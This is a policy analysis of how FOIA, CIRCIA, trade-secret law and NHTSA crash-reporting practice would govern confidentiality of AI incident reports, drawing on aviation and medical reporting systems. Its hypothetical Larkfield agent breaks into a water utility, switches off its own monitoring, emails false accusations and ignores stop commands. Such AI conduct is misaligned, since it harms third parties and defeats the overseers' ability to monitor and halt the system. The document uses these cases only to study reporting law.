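Exemption 3 applies when another law either forbids disclosure or sets specific criteria for withholding. The NSA has an unusually strong one, a 1959 law that protects information about its organization, functions and activities, which courts read broadly. After hackers attacked Google in 2010, an advocacy group called the Electronic Privacy Information Center requested the NSA's communications with the company. The NSA refused even to confirm that any existed. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012, partly because companies might hesitate to contact the agency if their messages could become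 public. The NSA would probably also refuse to confirm that it had Larkfield's report. NIST has no law nearly as broad, so the journalist has a much better chance of getting the same report there.

**Law enforcement.** NIST doesn't enforce laws, and a report doesn't become a law enforcement record just because NIST receives it. That may change if the FBI asks for a copy. In *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a document the government first collected for another purpose can become a law enforcement record once investigators compile it for law enforcement purposes. The FBI could then withhold anything whose release would interfere with the case while the case remained open. In a criminal investigation, it could also withhold what Larkfield had told it in confidence, even after the case closed.

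The target of an FBI investigation is less clear. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires intentional access, and that no one is clearly responsible when an AI agent acts by itself. An investigation with no likely defendant might not stay open for long. CISA could argue that preventing attacks is a law enforcement purpose. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2014 for emergency plans at dams on the Mexican border.

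**Classification.** Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information if the government controls it, it fits a listed category such as weaknesses in infrastructure, and its release could damage national security. Larkfield wrote its report from its own knowledge, so officials would struggle to classify the original, and receiving a copy doesn't give them control over what Larkfield tells other people. They can more easily classify their own analysis of the report. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but judges rarely overrule officials on national security. Because the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force and the NSA receives reports, the government will probably classify some of what it learns from AI incidents.

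### Three laws written for cyber incidents

Congress has already passed three laws that protect companies' reports about computer security. None was written with AI agents in mind.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and water to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once a final rule puts these duties into effect. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) said the rule was expected that September, but it was still awaiting White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). CIRCIA also protects voluntary reports to CISA, and under the statute that protection doesn't appear to depend on the rule taking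 effect.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical information about attacks and weaknesses. It is in force until December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the act through 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. If the act expires, it will continue to protect information that companies shared beforehand, but information they share afterward may get no protection.

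The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, created in 2002, has no expiry date. It covers nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives to CISA with a written request for protection. The program exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act and also requires officials to keep it secret. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

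| | CIRCIA | 2015 act | 2002 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the public get it through FOIA?** | No | No | No |
| **Can regulators use it against the company?** | Not against a covered infrastructure company, unless the regulator accepts CIRCIA reports in place of its own | Not to regulate the company's lawful activities | Not directly in a civil lawsuit, if the company filed in good faith |
| **Can people suing the company use it?** | No, including drafts written only for the report | The act has no general rule against it | Not directly in a civil lawsuit, if the company filed in good faith |

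All three also override state public records laws. If CISA forwarded a protected report to California, a newspaper couldn't get that copy from the state. The protection wouldn't cover a separate report that Larkfield had filed directly with California.

The most obvious omission from SB 53 is a privilege like CIRCIA's. If that privilege had applied to the warehouse accident, the injured worker's lawyer couldn't have obtained Larkfield's report or its drafts. She could still have demanded the original test results and the emails in which engineers put off the fix, because Larkfield hadn't created those solely for the report. A court can still get the facts, but the company doesn't have to give its opponent a convenient summary of them.

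### Whether an AI control incident qualifies

In a footnote, the three agencies distinguished control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. An agent that hacks a utility causes both kinds of incident, but one that makes an unauthorized payment may cause only a control incident.

The table shows how the three laws would apply to different versions of Larkfield's incident if Larkfield reported voluntarily to CISA and requested protection under the 2002 program. Its entries are interpretations of the statutes, which courts have not yet applied to AI agents.

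| What the agent did | CIRCIA | 2015 act | 2002 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in to the water utility and changed a pump schedule | Probably | Technical details only | Probably |
| Tried to log in to the utility and failed | Probably not | Technical details, if they reveal a weakness | Possibly |
| Switched off Larkfield's own monitoring without affecting anyone else | Possibly | Technical details only | Probably not |
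| Emailed false accusations to a newspaper | No | No | No |

The second row is a near miss. CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident excludes events that threaten a computer system without compromising it, so the act leaves out much of what the October guidance encourages companies to report. The 2002 program covers more of these events because it includes potential and threatened interference with infrastructure.

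Larkfield is less protected than it appears from the first row. CIRCIA's restriction on regulators' use of the information protects the infrastructure company that suffered the incident, which here is the utility. Larkfield, whose agent did the damage, would probably get the FOIA exemption and the privilege but not the use restriction. Under the 2015 act, a regulator could argue that breaking into a utility wasn't a "lawful" activity. That act also protects only the information needed to describe the threat. The password and the route the agent took would qualify, but the admission about the earlier test might not.

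Protection from disclosure also depends on which agency receives the report. CIRCIA and the 2002 program cover information that companies submit to CISA. If Larkfield reports only to NIST, or to a new office under Michael at the Pentagon, it will probably have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions, mainly the one for commercial information. A cautious lawyer would advise Larkfield to file with CISA first, request protection under the 2002 program and keep the technical indicators in a separate document. These steps are a lot of work for a voluntary report, and a company in a hurry could easily get them wrong.

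### Secrecy about the testing framework

Federal officials also learn about dangerous behavior by testing models themselves. Under a voluntary scheme that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, the NSA and NIST's AI center test advanced models before release. In November The Information reported that officials wouldn't disclose how the scheme works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

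The security argument for secrecy applies to test results, but much less to the scheme's procedures. A description of who decides, how long testing takes and what happens to a company's data would seldom help anyone misuse a model. Without that description, a developer can't tell whether a near miss it mentions during testing will reach a regulator, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies the same way.

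Requesters have a reasonable argument under FOIA for obtaining the procedures. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use the exemption for internal deliberations to hide the rules they actually apply. But this holding doesn't override classification or the NSA's 1959 law. As with Larkfield's report, a requester would do better to ask NIST first.

### Bills in Congress

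Three bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Their comparison covers testing, licensing and liability, but not who could read companies' incident reports. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have required incident reports from any developer above California's computing threshold, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

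A mandatory reporting law with no confidentiality clause could leave companies with less protection than they have now. The 2002 program covers only voluntary submissions, so it wouldn't protect a report that the new regulator had the power to demand. CIRCIA wouldn't apply to a report that went to the Commerce Department. The regulator could rely on the law enforcement exemption during an investigation and on the commercial exemption for some passages, but would have to release the rest. Readers who think the present rules are too secretive might welcome this. However, companies' lawyers would expect disclosure and write the reports guardedly, especially under the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

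If lawmakers want such a clause, it must specifically cite Exemption 3, because statutes enacted since 2009 qualify for that exemption only if they do so. A general promise that reports will be "confidential" wouldn't be enough. Lawmakers could copy CIRCIA's privilege for the report and its drafts while letting the regulator publish dates, types of harm and other non-sensitive fields.

Other proposals would send information to agencies that disclose very little. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary testing scheme with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). What the NSA learned in those reviews would fall under its 1959 law unless Congress provided otherwise. A separate proposal would create an AI incident reporting program at the Defense Department. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for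 DOD*, a note by the law firm Wiley, warns that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if officials then widely circulate reports of the models' weaknesses.

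## Trade-secret claims and who checks them

A developer that relies on FOIA's commercial exemption chooses which passages to mark as confidential. It knows far more than the agency about what rivals could use, and it usually loses nothing by marking too much. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving to the US road safety agency, which publishes the reports with the redactions visible, so they show how well officials check confidentiality claims.

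### What counts as a trade secret

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main US federal law on the subject, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include taking a product apart to see how it works.

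EU Directive 2016/943 sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. "Secret" means that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have ready access to it. A combination of well-known facts can qualify if the combination itself isn't well known.

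The two laws would probably give the same answers for a typical AI incident report.

| Content | Likely to qualify? | Main difficulty for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Yes, if the developer hasn't published it | A model's name and version reveal almost nothing about its architecture |
| Training data | Yes, for the choice of sources and their proportions | The EU AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary |
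| Safeguard design | Yes, for settings and detection methods | Users can discover some safeguards by testing them |
| Number of affected users | Seldom | The number of victims usually says little about the business |
| The fact that a failure occurred | Rarely | Victims often know, and a rival can't build anything with it |

The number of affected users can occasionally reveal valuable information to a competitor. If Larkfield reports that a fault affected 4,000 people and that they make up 2% of its customers, a rival can work out that Larkfield has 200,000 customers. Deleting the percentage prevents this calculation.

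Larkfield could argue that even the fact of a failure is valuable, because American courts accept that knowing what doesn't work can be a trade secret. If Larkfield spent $20 million discovering that a training method produces models that ignore stop commands, a rival that learned this could skip the experiment. But this argument only supports keeping the explanation of the failure secret. A rival that learned only that a robot ignored a stop command would still have to do its own research to find out why.

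Larkfield may want to hide its monitoring from criminals more than from competitors, but both definitions of a trade secret require economic or commercial value. Security would often be the more honest reason for withholding passages about safeguards. Neither definition depends on whether the public needs the information, so a dangerous design can be a valid trade secret.

### How Argus Leader widened the commercial exemption

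Most disputes over FOIA's Exemption 4 are about the word "confidential", because commercial or financial information that isn't a trade secret has to be confidential to qualify. From 1974, courts generally treated information that companies had to submit as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain.

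The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in 2019, after the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked for the amounts that individual stores had taken in food stamps. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether a company needs that assurance. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, beyond mere embarrassment.

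A company can meet the majority's test for almost anything by being consistently secretive. Later rulings have limited it in three ways:

- **Harm.** The newspaper's request predated FOIA's 2016 rule on foreseeable harm. Several courts now read that rule to require genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests, which restores much of what Breyer wanted.
- **Evidence.** An agency has to prove how the company treats the information. In March 2026 a judge found that the National Cancer Institute hadn't justified withholding a medical journal's emails, because its witness hadn't explained how he or she knew the journal's privacy practices, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026).
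- **Commercial character.** In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), a case about suppliers of execution drugs, a federal appeals court held that information isn't commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences.

All three would matter for Larkfield's report on the water utility. Larkfield's admission that its agent had tried the same thing in an earlier test might well be information the company keeps private, but NIST would still have to show that it is commercial and that releasing it would do more than make Larkfield look careless.

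### From a company's mark to a lawsuit

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a fairly detailed procedure for confidentiality claims. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out what a company must do to claim confidentiality for a crash report, and federal rules and court decisions govern the later stages.

1. The company ticks a box beside each field it considers confidential. In the free-text narrative, it must also put brackets around the particular words.
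2. It sends the agency's chief counsel a letter giving its reasons, a signed certificate, and two copies of the report, one complete and one redacted.
3. The chief counsel accepts or rejects the claim. Until then, the marked material stays secret.
4. A member of the public can request the material under FOIA, appeal a refusal within the agency and then sue.
5. The company can join that lawsuit to defend its claim. If the agency decides to release the material, the company can bring its own suit to stop it, known as a reverse-FOIA suit.

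Nobody outside the company and the agency takes part in the first three steps. Officials also risk more by disclosing information than by withholding it. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to release trade secrets without legal authority, while the worst result of withholding too much is that the agency loses a lawsuit. A cautious official will therefore accept a doubtful claim and wait to see whether anyone objects.

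Few people challenge trade-secret claims. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, observed that most requesters give up because they lack the money, time or incentive to sue. A researcher named Whitfield was an exception. After a Florida driver died in 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA reported that crash rates had dropped once Tesla added a component called Autosteer. Whitfield asked for the data behind that claim and had to sue to get it, according to Salon (2019). He had the skill to analyze the data and found that most of the cars lacked the mileage figures needed for the comparison.

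### Waymo's suit against California

In 2022 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed California's equivalent of a reverse-FOIA suit. The documents at issue were its application for a permit to operate driverless cars and its answers to follow-up questions from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), though news coverage generally described the case as a fight over crash data.

According to the Superior Court of California's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the DMV told Waymo in October 2021 that someone had requested the application, and invited the company to supply a redacted copy. The requester challenged some of the redactions. Waymo withdrew a few of them in January, but the DMV said it would release everything unless a court ordered otherwise. Waymo sued, and by February 22 it had a preliminary injunction, a court order blocking the release while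 the case continued.

CleanTechnica (2022) reports that Waymo wanted to protect its emergency backup system and its internal process for assessing and correcting the causes of collisions. Some of this was probably valuable to competitors. But according to Techwire, the redacted copy also hid some of the DMV's questions. A regulator's question is unlikely to be a company's trade secret unless it repeats something the company said in confidence.

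No one argued that point in court. The DMV formally declined to oppose the injunction, and the unidentified requester never appeared. California's trade secret privilege doesn't apply when secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice. The judge found no evidence of either, which was almost inevitable because only Waymo presented evidence. She also found no urgency, since no one had claimed there was any.

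The case therefore only weakly supports Waymo's claims, but it shows how an AI company could win a similar case. If Larkfield sued to stop California's Office of Emergency Services from releasing a report, the Office might not oppose the suit, leaving that to the newspaper that had requested the report.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or "Level 2" driver assistance was in use at any time from 30 seconds before impact. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related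 series of violations.

The agency first issued the order in 2021 and amended it for the third time in April 2025, with effect from June. The amendment mostly reduced the burden on companies:

- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, where the previous version gave them one day for a first report.
- They report minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly, and generally only if damage exceeds $1,000 or the vehicle hit something.
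- When several companies know about a crash, usually only one must report it.
- Crashes involving Level 2 systems no longer qualify merely because a tow truck removed a vehicle. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, criticized this change for leaving out crashes that cause serious damage but no serious injury.

NHTSA publishes the data every month. It ruled in advance that most fields in the form can't be confidential, because the police and public crash databases already make that kind of information available. Citing *Argus Leader*, it also told companies that they had "no assurance" of secrecy for those fields. This warning makes it much harder for a company to argue later that it relied on a promise.

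Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields. A federal judge considered the same three kinds of information in *WP Co. v. NHTSA*, which the *Washington Post* brought in 2024 over reports on driver assistance.

| Field | What readers could learn | Ruling on Tesla's data, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the automation system | Whether crashes became more or less common after an update | NHTSA may withhold it |
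| Whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, the conditions the system was built for | Whether drivers were using the system where it wasn't meant to work | NHTSA hadn't proved that release would do harm |
| Narrative | What happened, and who or what seems responsible | NHTSA may withhold it |

FOIA Advisor's summary explains that the judge looked at how each company treats its own information, not at industry custom. Tesla largely won because it had described its practices in detail. NHTSA couldn't justify withholding other manufacturers' data of the same kinds, because it had little evidence beyond their requests for secrecy and its own decisions to grant them.

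The judge also counted NHTSA's past leniency in Tesla's favor, holding that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on the agency "routinely" granting its requests, with few exceptions. An AI regulator that approves every claim in its first few years, perhaps because it is short of staff, could find it hard to become stricter later. Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026) reports that Tesla has also sought assurances of confidentiality abroad. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more advanced driver assistance software.

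### Who redacted, and what outsiders missed

By May 2026, Tesla had reported 17 crashes of its robotaxis, which have an employee on board to prevent accidents, and had redacted every narrative in full. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, found that Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so. Waymo and other competitors published their narratives. Tesla also redacted its narratives for driver assistance crashes.

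The problem predates the robotaxis. In 2023, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Congress that companies had heavily redacted their crash narratives and that the redactions "may not be limited to" confidential business information, according to Torque News.

Without the narratives, readers knew that a Tesla robotaxi had hit a cyclist but not how. Electrek calculated that the robotaxis were crashing at nearly ten times the rate of human drivers, but readers couldn't tell how many of those crashes a better driver would have avoided.

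In May 2026, Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 narratives. Most of the crashes turned out not to be the automated system's fault, although Electrek considered a few concerning. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a human was driving the car remotely in at least two of them. An analyst working from the redacted data would have blamed the software for those crashes. The redactions had hidden a weakness in Tesla's remote driving and much evidence in Tesla's favor.

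Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an update fixed a problem or caused one. They also need the operational design domain to tell whether a system failed in ordinary conditions or a driver had switched it on somewhere it wasn't designed to operate. The close equivalents in an AI incident report are the model version and whether the customer was using the model for a purpose its developer allowed.

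Besides redaction, missing usage data makes incident reports hard to interpret. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the dataset alone. Waymo provides such data voluntarily, and Fortune (2026) reports that it has logged over 127 million miles and cut injury-causing crashes by 80%. AI regulators will have the same difficulty if they publish incidents without any measure of use, since ten failures in a million conversations is a rate 1,000 times higher than ten in a billion.

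Follow-up documents can be harder to obtain than the original reports. In September 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months late. The public could read the agency's letter, but Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep marked parts of the reply confidential. When NHTSA asked about the robotaxi fleet that summer, it released no public version of Tesla's answers, as Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) noted. Publishing only the first report of an AI incident would leave a similar gap, because the cause usually appears in later reports.

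### Do companies claim too much?

Tesla's robotaxi narratives are the strongest evidence that companies claim trade secrecy too broadly. NHTSA tells companies to tailor their claims narrowly, but Tesla used the same sentence to withhold 17 different accounts. Competitors that publish their narratives have evidently stayed in business. Tesla released its own less than a year after the first of those crashes, and they were mostly ordinary descriptions of collisions. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) describes such narratives as a valuable source for researchers and objects that the order lets companies redact potentially critical details.

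Tesla gave more substantial reasons for keeping the version data confidential. In the *Post* case it argued that rivals could work out which versions crash most often, judge the strengths and weaknesses of its features, and use that knowledge to improve their own. Newsio (2025) reports these arguments and the newspaper's reply that any Tesla driver can see which version the car is running. The judge wasn't persuaded by the reply, because one driver's screen doesn't reveal a pattern across thousands of cars. This seems right as a reading of the law, but it is harder to defend as policy, because one of the main purposes of incident reporting is to help other manufacturers avoid the same failures.

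Besides protecting trade secrets, Tesla may want to keep its crash narratives confidential because it fears an unfair comparison with other manufacturers. Its cars transmit a lot of data, so it learns about crashes that a manufacturer with less connected cars would never hear of. NHTSA warns that such a company may report more crashes for that reason alone. Tesla's fear would be reasonable, but the remedy is to publish mileage and explain the differences in reporting, because hiding the narratives makes the comparison worse.

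Waymo publishes what happened in its crashes but sued to keep details of how its system works confidential, which suggests where a sensible line might be. Larkfield could likewise disclose that a model ignored a stop command while protecting the design of the software that was supposed to enforce it. According to Slashdot, Waymo warned in its suit that forced disclosure would have a "chilling effect across the industry". This concern is weaker for crash reports because companies must file them anyway, though they could respond to disclosure by writing vaguer reports.

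This evidence is limited because it comes from one unusually secretive company, Tesla, and the judge upheld Tesla's claims for two of the three fields. But the crash data show that a company can withhold every narrative for months under a system that already requires it to give reasons, bracket the text it claims is confidential and sign a certificate.

### Remedies

NHTSA's most effective measure was probably its advance ruling that most fields can never be confidential. Officials don't have to argue over whether the date or severity of each crash is confidential, and companies know before they file what will become public. An AI authority could do the same for the date, the type of harm, the affected sector and the model's name. It could treat the number of affected users as public unless a company showed that the figure would reveal something confidential.

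SB 53 makes developers justify redactions in the safety documents they publish, but no official has to approve the reasons. Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets without setting a procedure for testing a claim. By contrast, the US law on toxic chemicals, which Congress rewrote in 2016, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and, within 90 days, at least a quarter of most other kinds of claim. Reviewing a sample would suit a small AI office, provided companies couldn't predict which claims it would check.

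A stricter version would publish marked material automatically if the agency missed its deadline. This would put pressure on slow officials, but it could also release a real secret because an official was away. Such a mistake is difficult to undo. *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling that let a federal agency claw back documents it had released in error, but a competitor that had already read a secret would still know it. Warning the company a week before publication would reduce the risk.

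**Penalties.** A 1986 US law on chemical hazards set a $25,000 penalty for each frivolous trade secret claim. If an AI authority reviewed a quarter of claims and caught every frivolous one in its sample, the expected penalty per frivolous claim would be $6,250, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. Officials would also struggle to prove that a claim was frivolous rather than just optimistic. Losing confidentiality might deter companies more than a fine. NHTSA already treats a confidentiality claim over a narrative as invalid if the company ticks the box but doesn't bracket any words. An authority could extend this rule to companies that bracket everything, giving them a few days to submit a narrower claim before it publishes the whole text.

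Under the 2016 chemicals law, most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. That is too long for most AI incidents, because developers replace their models much faster. Two years might be enough for customer numbers and retired safeguards, and developers could renew claims for an architecture still in use. The five-year presumption in *Baumeister* works similarly. An expiry date also spares officials from having to judge each claim correctly at the start, when they know least about the incident.

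## Does confidentiality make companies report more?

Tesla hid its crash narratives from the public, but it still had to file them. Another argument for secrecy, which doesn't depend on trade secrets, is that people report more incidents and describe them more frankly if outsiders can't read what they write. This candor argument has four premises:

1. The reporter can choose whether to report, or at least how much to admit.
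2. The reporter expects to suffer if outsiders read the report.
3. Confidentiality would remove most of that risk.
4. Officials do more good with the extra information than doctors, customers or rival companies would have done with open reports.

Most of the evidence comes from aviation and medicine, and it concerns employees far more often than companies.

### Why pilots write to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA airliner made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events among the origins of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a first version in 1975, and NASA took over the next year.

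Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may call its author for details. NASA then returns the strip with the author's name, destroys the original and adds selected accounts to a public database. NASA removes the names of both people and companies. In 2012 the program's director said that it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports, according to the business aviation group NBAA (2012).

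Pilots also get protection from punishment. Under a rule reproduced in NASA (2016), the FAA can't use their reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her license if the violation was inadvertent and didn't show incompetence, she has no other violation in the past five years, and she can prove with the returned strip that she wrote to NASA within ten days. A pilot who suspects that a controller has already reported her therefore has a good reason to write to NASA, even if she doesn't care who reads her account.

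NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. This growth is weak evidence about the effect of confidentiality, because NASA has offered it from the start. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, so the volume seems to depend heavily on how much people fly. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the aviation safety reference work SKYbrary, advises caution about any statistics based on these counts. Still, aviation workers do report their own mistakes in large numbers to an agency that can't punish them.

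NASA keeps the reporter's identity secret and publishes many of the accounts. In California, officials know which company filed an AI incident report, but the public can't read what happened.

### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

The closest thing to a test of confidentiality alone comes from Danish aviation. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation authority, describes how the country's freedom of information law forced the authority in 1997 to reveal what was in its incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996. Denmark had not yet given reporters immunity, so the loss of confidentiality is the most likely cause. But this compares only two years in one small country, and something else may have contributed.

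The Danish parliament responded in 2001 with a law that required pilots, controllers and other license holders to report incidents, barred officials from disclosing the reports, and barred prosecutors from using a report against its author. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that reporters get immunity only if they file within 72 hours, and that the immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. License holders who fail to report can be fined, and officials who breach confidentiality face punishment.

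Reports then rose sharply. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, puts the increase in flight reports at over 75%. Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators. That increase overstates the change in candor, because the new system also collected many kinds of event that controllers hadn't reported before. A fairer comparison is the number of reports of aircraft coming too close together, which roughly tripled over the same period, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

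These figures don't show how much of the increase came from confidentiality, immunity or the threat of a fine. Other countries' experience suggests that punishment affects reporting a great deal. After Dutch police prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over an incident at Amsterdam's airport, controllers reported less, which FlightGlobal presented as a sign that people had learned to avoid drawing attention to themselves. In New Zealand, people who file compulsory reports can ask for their identity to be kept secret, but they rarely do. Yet the country's aviation authority told GAIN Working Group E that many people hesitate to report because the law makes carelessness an offense.

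| Case | What changed | What happened to reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1997 | Reports lost their confidentiality | Reports in 1998 were half the 1996 level |
| Netherlands, 2000 | Police prosecuted three controllers | Controllers reported less |
| Denmark, 2001 | Reporting became compulsory, confidential and mostly safe from punishment | Flight reports rose by over 75%, and reports of aircraft too close together tripled |

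The EU has since adopted a similar package for all its members. Regulation 376/2014, which took effect in November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report specified incidents within 72 hours. Their employers have another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Article 15 bars authorities and companies from using the information to assign blame or liability, or for any purpose except aviation safety. Under Article 16, governments generally can't bring proceedings over an unintentional violation they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. Employers can't punish the reporter either, except for willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

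A Dutch broadcaster requested reports connected with the shooting down of Flight MH17 over Ukraine, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that neither the public nor the press had a right to them. Governments must still publish an anonymized safety review every year. Because the regulation combines mandatory reporting, secrecy and protection from punishment, any change in reporting after 2015 would be as hard to explain as the change in Denmark.

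### A privilege for hospitals

American hospitals instead fear that a patient's lawyer will read their account of a mistake. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send such accounts to specialist bodies called patient safety organizations. The material is privileged in almost all court and disciplinary proceedings and exempt from freedom of information requests. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks it can be fined. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, so patients can still get their own.

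The privilege Congress created protects voluntary analysis, but it generally doesn't cover reports that hospitals must file under other laws. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a patient could obtain incident records that state law required the hospital to keep.

Most of the evidence that a privilege encourages reporting comes from what people say they would do. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports, though doctors have an obvious interest in saying so. The federal health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals actually worked with a patient safety organization, roughly ten years after the first ones opened. Many hospitals evidently found the privilege useful, but about two-fifths did not work with one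 of these organizations, perhaps because they had to pay fees or already had systems of their own.

### The device reports that surgeons couldn't read

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, ran a program for two decades that shows how secrecy can do harm. Manufacturers normally have to report serious injuries and malfunctions individually, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database. Under the program, called Alternative Summary Reporting, a manufacturer could instead send the FDA a spreadsheet of events that the agency considered well known. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions from individual reporting, according to Endovascular Today's *CDRH Provides Statement on Efforts to Increase Transparency in Medical Device Reporting*.

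The program was meant to save paperwork, since about 15 staff members were reading thousands of nearly identical reports a month. But the spreadsheets went into a separate database that the public couldn't see. Kaiser Health News exposed the program in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, which found that even a former head of the FDA had never heard of it. In June 2019 the FDA released the data, which covered 5.7 million incidents (Lupkin, 2019, *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*).

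Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, were among the exempt devices. Surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw one lock up while he was helping to remove an appendix. He searched the public database and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000.

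Deaths still had to appear in the public database, so surgeons could learn that staplers sometimes killed people, but not how often the devices misfired or how manufacturers compared. Kaiser Health News quotes a consultant who said sales representatives could show doctors the public reports and leave out the rest. Patients agreed to operations on the same incomplete information. One man suffered brain damage after what his surgeon said was a stapler misfire, and his wife asked why doctors didn't have the real numbers. The manufacturer denied that the stapler was defective.

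The FDA defended the program as an efficient way to review familiar problems and said the program had not reduced the quality of its reviews. Yet it had kept staplers in its lowest-risk category, along with tongue depressors. The agency announced a safety review the day after the investigation appeared, according to California Healthline's *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*. Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reports that the FDA then disclosed 56,000 hidden reports from 2011 to 2018, and that its advisers recommended stricter regulation. The agency reclassified the devices in 2021. This is strong evidence that officials will not necessarily act on a report just because they have it.

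The program also offers evidence on whether companies need secrecy to report. Medtronic, a leading manufacturer, filed about 1,000 public reports on surgical staples in 2015, when it had an exemption, and 11,000 in 2018, when it no longer did. Most of the increase probably consists of reports that would previously have gone into the hidden database, so it doesn't show that publicity makes companies more candid. But Medtronic still filed thousands of reports knowing that surgeons, rivals and lawyers could read them. FDA's *MDR Data Files* states that the agency now receives over two million device reports a year, and they generally go into a public database.

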